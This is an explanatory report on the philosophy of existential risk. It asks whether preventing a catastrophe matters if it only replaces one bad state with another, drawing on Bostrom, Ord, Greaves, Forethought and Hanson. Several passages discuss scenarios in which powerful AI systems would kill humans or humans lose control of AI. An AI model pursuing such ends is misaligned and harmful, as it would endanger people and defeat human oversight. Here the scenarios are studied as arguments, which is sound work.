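# Does preventing a catastrophe have value if it only replaces one bad state with another?

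## What the argument says, and the ideas needed to assess it

In moral philosophy and the study of existential risk, the replacement claim is that a catastrophe would only replace one state of the world with another that is no worse, so preventing it gains little or nothing. It is an objection to the common view that few things matter as much as avoiding existential risks. People make the claim about wars, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction and the passing of power to artificial minds.

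Suppose that one government rules the whole world. It censors the press, watches its citizens and imprisons its opponents. A war then kills tens of millions of people and brings the government down, and the victors set up a second world government that represses people in much the same way. Preventing the war would have saved the lives of those who died in it. Whether it would also have improved the centuries afterwards, when people would have lived under repression either way, depends on facts missing from this description, such as how long each government would last and whether anyone could ever remove it.

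### Four forms of the claim

In this report, the "saved future" is the one that follows if somebody prevents the catastrophe, and it has its own risks and faults. The "post-catastrophe future" is the one that follows if the catastrophe happens, and it may have no people in it. Defenders of the replacement claim give four different grounds for it.

One is that values would have changed anyway. Even without the war, the grandchildren of the old government's founders might have cared about quite different things from their grandparents, in which case the victors' foreign values are no special loss. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar question about artificial intelligence in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his paraphrase, they argue that knowing a mind was produced by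 evolution or training tells us little about what it will want in other conditions, just as it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. But evolution produced human minds too, so if this reasoning is sound, it is also hard to predict what our own descendants will want. And if any large change in values destroys all value, the saved future loses it as well. The replacement claim still requires showing that the change in the saved future would have been about as bad as the one the catastrophe brings, and would have happened about as soon.

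A bolder ground for the argument is that those who come after would be no worse. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves allows that it need not be a catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if genetically altered humans, AI or some mutated competitor replaced *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species. The newcomers would need the properties that made humans special, namely intelligence and sentience (roughly, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad). She adds that even an AI without sentience might qualify if it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Anyone who relies on this ground therefore has to argue for the successors' merits, not just point out that there would be successors.

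Others say that the world we would save is itself bad. They ask why we should preserve the old government if it was a tyranny. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) discusses several writers who extend this thought to humanity as a whole. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or no conscious life at all. Todd May thinks we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable, because humans inflict so much torment on animals. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) explores the more cautious position that we may not know whether the long-term future is good on balance. None of these views settles the matter alone, because the future we save, even if bad, may still be better than what would replace it.

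The final claim is that another loss would follow, or that others would take our place. If this war had not brought the old government down, perhaps the next one would have. And if a catastrophe left the Earth without people, something else might eventually build a civilisation here. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post from a research group, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that another intelligent species might evolve and fill the vacancy, though its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The gap between the two futures narrows if further catastrophes are likely, because the saved future is then shorter, or if a successor is likely, because the post-catastrophe future is then less empty. But we can't conclude that either possibility closes the gap without estimating how likely these events are and how much time they would take.

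### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines as a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom says that a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for ten years, would be extremely horrible, but he classes both as endurable because the harm would not be permanent and humanity could eventually recover. The war in the opening example may therefore fall outside the definition. That depends on whether the second government, or the damage from the fighting, permanently rules out something that was still possible under the first government.

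The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way this could happen, but there are others. Civilisation might collapse everywhere and never recover. Or, as Ord later puts it, civilisation might remain intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value and no way out. Greaves, who has since refined such definitions, adds a less dramatic example, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely.

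Neither Bostrom nor Ord rules out the replacement claim by definition. Ord's "humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents to which we give rise, so a future without *Homo sapiens* is not automatically a loss. Bostrom says that his account of extinction assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. If it were better not to exist, he says, a collective decision to die out should not count as an existential disaster. People who think the saved world is bad reject that assumption, and answering them requires an argument about value.

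Lock-in is a state of values, institutions or power that has become practically irreversible. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example similar to the opening one. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. The worst of the damage came before the eruption, when the regime became permanent.

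Real cases will seldom be so clear. Greaves points out that an observer shortly after a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, however likely that looked. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore change their example to leave humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, because we would want to avoid it for the same reasons. But calling it one seems odd if humanity later escapes and recovers, since the loss was then not permanent.

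Cotton-Barratt and Ord address this problem by using expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A regime that people have a fair chance of overthrowing has a higher expected value than an equally harsh one that they will almost certainly never overthrow, even though daily life under the two is the same. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. On this definition, potential comes in degrees, and a world that has already lost most of its potential can still lose most of what remains.

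### The baseline

To find the effect of an action, we compare what happens with it to what would happen without it, which is called the baseline. If the action is preventing the war, the baseline is the world in which the war takes place and the second government comes to power. A free and peaceful world would be better than either government, but it is not part of this comparison.

We also need to be careful about how we describe the world without the catastrophe. Mogensen borrows an example from Jeff McMahan's work on the harm of death, in which a bus kills a young woman who absentmindedly steps off the kerb. If we imagine that the collision had been slightly less violent, she survives for a few weeks with severe injuries, and her death wrongly seems a small loss. McMahan proposes that we instead imagine that the collision never happened, and keep as much as possible of her life up to that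 moment. Mogensen suggests treating extinction in the same way. Otherwise one could always argue that if the disaster had not killed everyone on the day it did, it would have done so soon afterwards, and no extinction would ever be a tragedy.

Mogensen says this approach has limits. When someone dies of a long illness, it may be impossible to remove the illness without changing the person's past. Climate change raises a similar difficulty, because a history without any warming is too different from our own.

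How bad the accident was is also a different question from how much a particular rescue would achieve. A shout that makes the woman jump back gives her decades of life, while one that turns a fatal collision into a crippling one may give her only a few weeks. Similarly, a treaty that removes the causes of the war achieves much more than one that delays it for a year. When somebody says that another loss would follow anyway, the treaty that only delays the war is the one that should worry us.

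### Three moral views

Two people may agree on every fact about both futures and still disagree about which is better, because they disagree about what makes an outcome good.

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, whoever has it. To compare the two governments, we add up how well people fare under each, over all the generations it lasts, and in whatever comes afterwards. Because there could be so many future lives, early extinction is an enormous loss on this view if those lives would mostly be good, but the sum counts in favour of extinction if they would mostly be bad.

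On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or who will exist in any case. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child deprive no one, because the child never exists. The people who die in the war count fully. The view's treatment of people born a century later is less clear, because a war changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Hardly anyone living under the second government would have existed under the first, and therefore much of the long-run difference between the governments may not count. Greaves notes that the implications of this kind of view for the badness of extinction are also less clear.

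A related idea, the procreation asymmetry, is that adding a life that is not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding a life that is worth living makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers have inferred that extinction would be an improvement, because any future will contain some miserable lives and the happy ones add no value. Mogensen thinks this inference fails because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, which people who accept the asymmetry have good reason to deny.

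His reason is an argument from John Broome about two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Suppose that Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5, and we then add Beom-seok with a welfare of 1, a life barely worth living. According to the asymmetry, this is not worse than before. It would be better still if each of them had 4, since the same two people would exist, the total would be higher and they would be equal. But if 5 and 1 is not worse than Afryea alone, and 4 and 4 is better than 5 and 1, then 4 and 4 cannot be worse than Afryea alone. Yet Afryea has lost a unit of welfare, and the only other change, the addition of Beom-seok, has somehow cancelled out her loss even though we assumed it was neutral.

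Added lives can cancel out good things too, which is a problem for this defence of survival. In the earlier example, Afryea exists alone at 5. By similar reasoning, a world in which she has 6 and Beom-seok has 1 cannot be better, even though she has gained and his life is worth living. So a person who accepts the asymmetry may struggle to say that human survival makes things better, even if other values count in its favour and all the future lives are good.

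Downside-focused views give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. The extreme version is negative utilitarianism, which holds that an outcome with more total suffering is worse, however much happiness it also contains. Mogensen traces it to Karl Popper's remark that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though Popper later disowned this reading. The usual objection comes from J. J. C. Smart, who imagined a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. He argued that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of using it, since everyone alive will suffer at least a little if they go on living. Strictly, this does not follow, because animals would survive and go on suffering. Few philosophers now take the extreme version seriously, but many accept that suffering calls for a response that a mere absence of pleasure does not.

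How these views bear on the replacement claim depends heavily on what kind of future follows the catastrophe. They differ most about an empty future and much less about an oppressive one. Greaves expects that even people who doubt that early extinction would be very bad will probably regard a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

### Why two bad states need not be equally bad

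The opening example is persuasive largely because the word "repressive" describes both governments. But a ten-year prison sentence and a life sentence are both bad, and no prisoner would be indifferent between them. The two governments might also differ in how long they last, how many people they imprison, and what they do to them. The replacement claim holds only if the second government is about as good as the first, or better.

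Two governments can differ greatly in value even if daily life under them is identical. Suppose the first government had an ageing leadership and a divided army, so its subjects had some hope of getting rid of it, but the victors have surveillance good enough to stop any revolt. Most of the future's potential value was already lost before the war, and the war then removes most of what remained. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, that makes the war a second existential catastrophe.

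The comparison can also favour the second government. If nobody could remove the first government, and the second is weak and quarrelsome, the war has given people a chance of freedom they did not have before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises expected value. Preventing the war would still have saved the people who died in it, but it would have left those who came later worse off. If we know only that one repressive government followed another, we cannot tell which case we are in.

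To assess a replacement claim, we first describe the two futures and how they differ, and ask whether the change would have happened anyway. We then value what would follow the catastrophe, and after that the world that would be saved, allowing for the risk that something else destroys it. Finally, we add what a comparison of end states leaves out, and decide what to do given how uncertain most of these judgements are.

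## Writing down the two futures and the difference between them

Let K be the value of the saved future and C the value of the post-catastrophe future. Nobody knows exactly how either future would go, so both numbers are expected values. Suppose that the war in the opening example has a probability p of happening, and that a peace treaty would lower this to q. Without the treaty, the expected value of the future is pC + (1 − p)K. With the treaty, it is qC + (1 − q)K. Subtracting the first from the second gives the value of the treaty:

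Value of prevention = (p − q) × (K − C)

Prevention is worth the cut in probability multiplied by the difference in value between the two futures. The starting level of risk doesn't affect the result, so cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%, provided K and C are the same in both cases. C has to include everything the catastrophe brings, so the deaths in the war count even if the government that follows is no worse than the old one.

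Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and life under the old government is so bad that K is −10. The value of a treaty that makes war one percentage point less likely then depends on what the war would lead to.

| What follows the war | C | K − C | Value of a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally bad future | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| A much crueller government | −40 | 30 | +0.30 |
| Human extinction | 0 | −10 | −0.10 |

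The saved world is the same in every row. If the war would have led to an equally bad future, K = C and preventing it gains nothing, as the replacement claim says. If the war would have led to a much crueller government, preventing it is valuable even though the saved world is worse than an empty one. If the war would have ended humanity, preventing it does harm. The value of prevention depends on both K and C, and showing that the old government was a tyranny gives evidence only about K.

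The condition K = C also does not require a zero point. If we add 1,000 to every value in the table, the differences stay the same, just as the gap between two temperatures does not depend on where the scale starts. So two people can agree that the second government would be worse than the first even if they disagree about whether life under either is worth living. They need to settle that question only when one of the two futures is empty.

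### Measuring the difference against extinction

K and C will hardly ever be exactly equal, so a defender of the replacement claim is more likely to say that the difference between them is small. We then need a benchmark for "small", and Greaves uses extinction. She takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. The "large fraction" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is then a large fraction of that amount. She deliberately leaves the fraction vague because the concept is vague, and says that 50% or 90% would both be reasonable.

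Suppose the world before the war has an expected value of 100, with extinction at 0. If the expected value under the second government is 40, the war has destroyed 60% of the value of the future, which makes it an existential catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% standard. If the expected value under the second government is 95, the war is not an existential catastrophe by any reasonable standard, but preventing it would still have saved 5% of the value of the future, which might be far more than most other projects could achieve.

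This benchmark works only if early extinction would be very bad. Suppose again that the saved future is worth −10. Extinction would then be an improvement of 10, or a "loss" of −10, and 90% of that loss is −9. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is more than −9, so the definition would count it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that anyone who doubts that extinction is bad needs a different benchmark, and that the right one depends on the reason for the doubt. If the reason is the harm humans do to animals, for instance, one could measure catastrophes against the value of the human lives alone. The difference K − C doesn't depend on this benchmark, because it compares the two futures directly.

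### Causing a bad future and discovering one

To calculate C, we have to suppose that the catastrophe happens and work out what the future would then be worth. The two ways of doing this can give very different answers.

Greaves illustrates the problem with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner core knows this. If the rest of humanity then finds out, it seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and that the discovery only informed people of it.

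Suppose that before the discovery, people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 0, and a 90% chance that they will overthrow it and reach a future worth 100. The expected value is 90. They then find documents that make it 95% likely that the regime is permanent.

One way to assess the discovery is to condition on it, which means keeping only the possibilities in which the documents turn up and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. The regime is permanent in most of these possibilities, so the expected value falls from 90 to 5. This loss of about 94% would make the discovery an existential catastrophe, even though the regime was just as permanent the day before.

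The other way is counterfactual imaging, which asks what would happen in each possibility if the discovery were added and everything it does not cause stayed the same. A regime that was already permanent remains so, but if people were going to overthrow it, they still can, and the documents must be forged or mistaken. The chance that the regime is permanent stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90. The takeover is still a catastrophe on this method, but the discovery is not.

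Greaves takes the distinction from decision theory, where the standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Imaging favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the closed box.

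She does not think conditioning would lead to bad decisions in the dictatorship case. People probably could not make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. She prefers imaging because it lets us say the discovery is evidence of a catastrophe without being one itself.

For replacement claims, though, the choice of method matters in practice. The outbreak of a war is evidence that governments were more reckless than we had thought, and reckless governments would probably have ruled badly in peacetime too. If we condition on the war, we count this recklessness as an effect of the war and set C too low. We should include the recklessness in both futures. K should also reflect it when we value the treaty, since the worlds in which a treaty makes the difference may be worse than the average peaceful world.

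The date of the evidence also matters. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. If we assess the takeover using what people knew in 2023, they already knew it had happened, so supposing that it happened doesn't change what they expect, and the takeover seems to have made the future no worse. One answer, Greaves suggests, is to use the evidence people had before the event. She also considers a definition based on objective chances, such as the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. On that definition, humanity's chance of a good future fell when the dictatorship took over, whether or not anybody knew. She has difficulty with this definition because different sciences describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which of them should supply the chances.

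### How the baseline changes the size of the loss

In Greaves's example "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. As in a similar example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the takeover is a catastrophe because it destroys expected value, even though the best future is still possible.

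Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship 0, and that humanity would be certain to get the free future without the takeover. The takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. Reducing the risk of the takeover by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.99.

Suppose that the regime is in power, and that a war threatens to destroy the resistance and with it the last chance of escape. For this war, K is 1 and C is 0, so a one-point cut in its probability is worth only 0.01. Comparing the war with a free world would overstate the value of preventing it by a factor of 100. The complaint that we would only be saving a tyranny is therefore partly right, but preventing the war still has some value because it preserves a 1% chance of escape.

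If people do escape, Greaves would describe the whole history as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. The escape raises the value of the future from 1 back to 100. It was still right to try very hard to prevent the takeover, given what people knew at the time.

### When prevention also changes the world it saves

So far, the treaty has changed only the probability of war. Many real measures would also change what life is like if they succeed. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, separates the two effects. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if we waste the time or money we could have used, and K₀ the expected value of the future if we then avoid one. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities if we act. The value of acting is:

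(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if there is no catastrophe.

The essay applies this to a case called "Strong World Government". Small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a powerful world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Suppose the future without a world government is worth 100 if humanity survives. Removing the extinction risk then has an existential impact of 0.01 × 100 = +1, and making civilisation less valuable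 has a trajectory impact of 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the world government makes things worse overall even though it removes the extinction risk.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this case against Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Maxipok favours the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

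The split in effect sets C, the value of the catastrophe, at 0. This causes no error when the catastrophe is extinction and we have assigned extinction a value of 0. But replacement claims are usually about catastrophes that leave something behind, and then the existential impact becomes (P₁ − P₀)(K₀ − C). Suppose the terrorists would set up their own regime instead of killing everyone, and its future would be worth 60. Preventing this gains only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the total effect of the world government falls from −4 to −4.6. If the terrorists' regime would be worth −400, preventing it gains 0.01 × 500 = 5, which exactly offsets the harm. If it would be worth less than −400, forming the world government is the better choice.

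We also need to be careful with percentages because, unlike differences, they depend on the zero point. The world government reduces value by 5 units in each of these versions. That is 5% of the gap between the saved future and extinction, but only 1% of the gap between the saved future and a regime worth −400.

An action might also improve the post-catastrophe future. If a 10% risk of the terrorists' regime remains whatever we do, and we could make life under it 20 units better, that would be worth 2 units in expectation. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, similarly thinks some people should be trying to improve the future we would get if humans lost control of AI. The more such work succeeds, the less prevention is worth, because the gap between K and C narrows. This is no objection to the work, since the gap narrows because the worse future improves.

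### Are futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would be a much better rule if trajectory impact were always small. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption that would keep trajectory impact small "Dichotomy". Under this assumption, almost all likely futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one of little or no value, and nothing we do can move the future outside them.

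Dichotomy would also make replacement claims easier to assess. If a very good future is worth 100 and all others about 0, then K is roughly 100 times the chance of a very good future if the catastrophe is prevented, and C is roughly 100 times the chance if it isn't. If those chances are 60% and 20%, K − C is about 40. To compare two oppressive societies, we would need to know only how likely each was to lead to a very good future.

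One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation which is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested something like this. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. An economic version of the argument is that people who become enormously rich soon run out of selfish uses for their money, so even a weak wish to do good would direct most of their spending. But they may be mistaken about what is good and spend the money on, for example, building vast numbers of temples to their god.

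Another argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit. If a hundred billion people at a time were living wonderfully happy and free lives on an Earth with a restored natural environment, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. Many different futures might therefore come close to the limit. This would support Dichotomy only if the limit were low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that we are not already near it.

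The greater problem is that badness does not seem to have a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could then vary enormously in value rather than cluster near zero, and even a tiny chance of the worst of them could outweigh everything good that survival might bring. According to the essay, someone with this combination of views might have to favour extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

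The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might produce more than a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. A future that missed the best use would be nearly worthless by comparison. Human experience provides some evidence for this kind of distribution. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling are less extreme than their causes.

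Likely uses of resources are also easy to confuse with possible ones. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but a car factory is still likely to produce one. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on how much better the best uses are.

Its main objection applies to all three arguments. Different groups may control different parts of the future, especially if people settle space and a group that holds a star system can easily defend it. Some groups might use their resources extremely well and others badly, so the value of the whole could lie anywhere in between. The essay adds that we are uncertain whether Dichotomy is true, and that averaging a distribution of futures that has two clusters with one that does not gives a distribution without two clusters. The exception is if the best futures would be far better under Dichotomy than otherwise, because Dichotomy would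 then dominate the average. The essay responds that comparing theories this way gives ever more weight to ever more extreme theories, with no natural place to stop.

The argument about different groups is stronger if there are only a few of them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay posted on an online forum, pointed out that the successes and failures of a vast number of independent groups would average out. Most surviving futures would then have about the same total value, and avoiding extinction before the groups divided would again matter most.

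Another commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, arguing that most lock-ins that could lead us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter also noted that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. I find the weaker claim more plausible than the strong one, but it is less useful for supporting replacement claims. Even if most lock-ins are terrible, we would still need to show that two particular oppressive futures are both terrible before concluding that they are about equally bad.

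The forum post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* suggests why Dichotomy might seem more convincing than it should. The length of our future may well be all or nothing, because we could die out within a thousand years or survive for billions. But its average quality could be anywhere between the best and worst possible. Replacement claims about extinction concern length, while those about governments and values concern quality, where we have much less reason to expect outcomes to fall into two clusters.

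### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill uses a simpler model to compare preventing catastrophes with improving the future in other ways. He estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving", or S, is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing", or F, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

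As an illustration, he sets S at 80% and F at 10%. If we eliminated the risk of not surviving, the chance of a future worth 10% of the best would rise by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2%. If we instead solved the problem of flourishing completely, we would have an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival.

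This ratio compares the sizes of two problems, and it is very sensitive to the numbers used: it is only 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. It also doesn't account for how hard each problem is to solve. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which sets out the model in full, estimates that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected but 10 to 100 times less tractable.

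In the example, removing the risk still gains 2% of the best feasible future, so the factor of 36 does not establish the replacement claim, even though it makes preventing catastrophes seem unimportant. A low F reduces what we gain by saving the world, because the saved world is less valuable, but the gain disappears only if the alternative is equally good.

The model leaves little room for that possibility. Forethought assumes that F is positive, gives extinction a value of 0, and counts an event as non-survival only if it practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of 0. If the second world government's future were worth 8% of the best feasible one, the war that brings it to power would not count as a failure to survive, and preventing the war would count as a small improvement in flourishing. Futures full of suffering also fall under F.

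If we drop this definition and let C take any value, the ratio changes a great deal. Take a 20% risk of a catastrophe and a saved future worth 10%, as before. If the post-catastrophe future is worth 8%, removing the risk gains 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%, and the flourishing problem is 180 times as large. If it is worth −50%, removing the risk gains 12%, and the ratio falls to 6. If it is worth −350%, removing the risk gains 72%, and the two problems are equally large. The value of prevention therefore depends at least as much on how good or bad the post-catastrophe future would be as on how good the saved future is.

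### When the same bad state arrives later

A single number for each future doesn't show when things happen. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. The value of the future is the area under this curve. If an action changes the curve, its value is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

This works only if value can be added up and each part of it belongs to a particular time. The total view meets both conditions, and so do some person-affecting views. A view that judges the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because the value of one century then depends on who lives in the others. Ord also gives equal weight to value in every period, however distant.

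An example from Greaves shows why the area between the curves matters, and not just where they end up. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world is the same as if none of this had happened. With enough victims, this would lose as much expected value as early extinction.

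Now consider a bad state that will come whether or not we prevent the war. Suppose that humanity produces 5 units of value a year under its present institutions and would produce 1 unit a year under the second government. If the war happens, the second government takes power in year 20. If we prevent the war, some other process brings an equally bad government to power in year 100. The two futures differ only in the 80 years between, when the future without the war is better by 4 units a year, so preventing the war is worth 80 × 4 = 320 units.

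This assumes that humanity's future ends on the same date either way, for instance because the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Ord contrasts this with an end that our own development brings about. If the second government would eventually destroy humanity after ruling for a fixed length of time, delaying its rise by 80 years also delays the end by 80 years. The delay then adds 80 years at 5 units without removing any of the later years at 1 unit, so it is worth 400. If life under the second government were worth −1 a year, the delay would be worth 480 with a fixed end date. It would still be worth 400 if the end date moved with the delay, because the bad period would last just as long.

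Ord applies the same reasoning to improvements. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so anyone who helped it along in one of them probably brought its benefits forward rather than created them. He thinks many supposedly permanent improvements are like this. He argues that reducing existential risk is important partly because an existential catastrophe is, by definition, irreversible or nearly so. Reducing the risk from 20% to 19% raises our chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which is worth as much as making every moment of the future 1.25% better.

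That calculation treats the post-catastrophe future as worth nothing. Ord considers this simplification harmless, because even if a tenth of the value remained, the true gain would be only 10% smaller. But it does matter for the replacement claim, because if nine tenths of the value remained, it would overstate the gain by a factor of ten.

When a defender of the claim says the bad state would have come anyway, the date it would have come matters just as much. Suppose humanity has a million years left. If preventing the war kept the second government's kind of rule from ever coming, prevention would be worth almost 4 million units. If the same kind of rule came in year 100 anyway, prevention would be worth 320 units, about 12,500 times less, though that still means 80 years of better lives for everyone alive in them. If equally bad rule didn't come until year 500,000, prevention would keep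 about half of its original value.

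## Would the values have changed anyway?

One argument for the replacement claim is that values would have changed even without the catastrophe. Robin Hanson has developed this argument at length, mostly in writing about AI. He thinks people who fear what AIs will want have overlooked how strange their own descendants' wishes would seem to them.

### Hanson's argument

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson makes three assumptions. Human culture is plastic enough that people can come to want very different things. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours, even if nobody builds an advanced AI. AI researchers call a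 system "unaligned" if its goals differ from people's, and by that standard our descendants will be unaligned too.

In a 2025 essay, he uses this to reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Besides the claim that a mind's origins reveal little about what it will later want, he attributes two premises to them. One is that powerful AIs would kill us to achieve most of the things they might want. The other is that happy or otherwise valuable states of mind are so rare that selection or training is unlikely to produce them.

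Hanson points out that this argument doesn't depend on the minds being artificial. We could divide all the future creatures that selection or training will change into a small group, "us", and a big group, "them". The argument would then be that we can't predict what they will want and they will be much stronger than us, so they will kill us, and we must prevent any big group of changed creatures from existing. But we will have changed too, and by the same reasoning we will be no happier than they are, so it hardly matters who wins.

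Hanson does not believe this conclusion. He thinks it shows that the premises "prove way too much", and he doubts them. To him, joy and happiness seem likely to be common, and we can probably learn something from a mind's history about what it will want. He adds that influence over AIs need not end with their early training, because people might spend a long time reacting to what AIs do and rewarding the behaviour they like.

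These doubts make the argument less useful to a defender of the replacement claim than it first appears. If the premises are false, as Hanson thinks, both futures may keep some value, and we still have to judge separately whether they keep the same amount. On that question, Hanson doesn't think AI is likely to destroy much more value than other future scenarios would, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

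Two readers of Hanson's essay disagreed about how well a mind's values can be predicted from its history. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable because evolution gives animals rough detectors for things that help them survive, and new things that closely resemble those will set the detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that this does not explain poetry, chess or monasticism, which nobody could have predicted from natural selection. If Lieder is even partly right, we can sometimes estimate which of two processes will change values more.

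In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson also argues that people fear AI more than they fear their grandchildren because they mistakenly see AIs as rivals rather than descendants. He says that for at least ten thousand years, humans have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture, not DNA, and that we are now passing our culture on to AIs. He compares the fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space eventually outnumber and kill those who stayed behind. He thinks it makes no sense to take Earth's side when nobody lives in space yet.

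The comparison does remove one reason for hostility, loyalty to our own side. But even without that loyalty, we could still care whether the people who settle space will keep slaves.

### Does the speed of change matter?

Some people accept Hanson's argument up to this point but say that AI would change values much faster than anything else could. Hanson replies that he expects culture to change human values quite fast too. He also isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the number of events the relevant creatures experience. On this view, a thousand years' worth of drift would be no worse if it happened in ten years.

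Hanson is right that calendar time has no value in itself. If minds that ran a hundred times faster than ours had a thousand years' worth of good experiences in ten years, those experiences would count in full on the total view. But this makes up for the shorter time only if everyone speeds up together. Humans would still take about twenty years to grow up, so they could not finish raising one generation in ten years, but could raise more than thirty in a thousand. If the old values made for better lives, the slow change therefore allows many more of those lives.

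Fast change can also endanger people who hold the old values. When values drift over centuries, those people usually die before the new values take over. If the same change takes ten years, they are still alive, and they are weaker than the people or machines who disagree with them. Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* describes this danger, which he thinks would exist without AI. Older minds might hope to retire peacefully and live off their investments, but he says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rates.

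### Has any generation chosen its future?

People who worry about AI often say humanity might lose control of its future. In a short forum post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that we ever had control in this sense. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and social hierarchies stricter. Nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either. He thinks no generation can really choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

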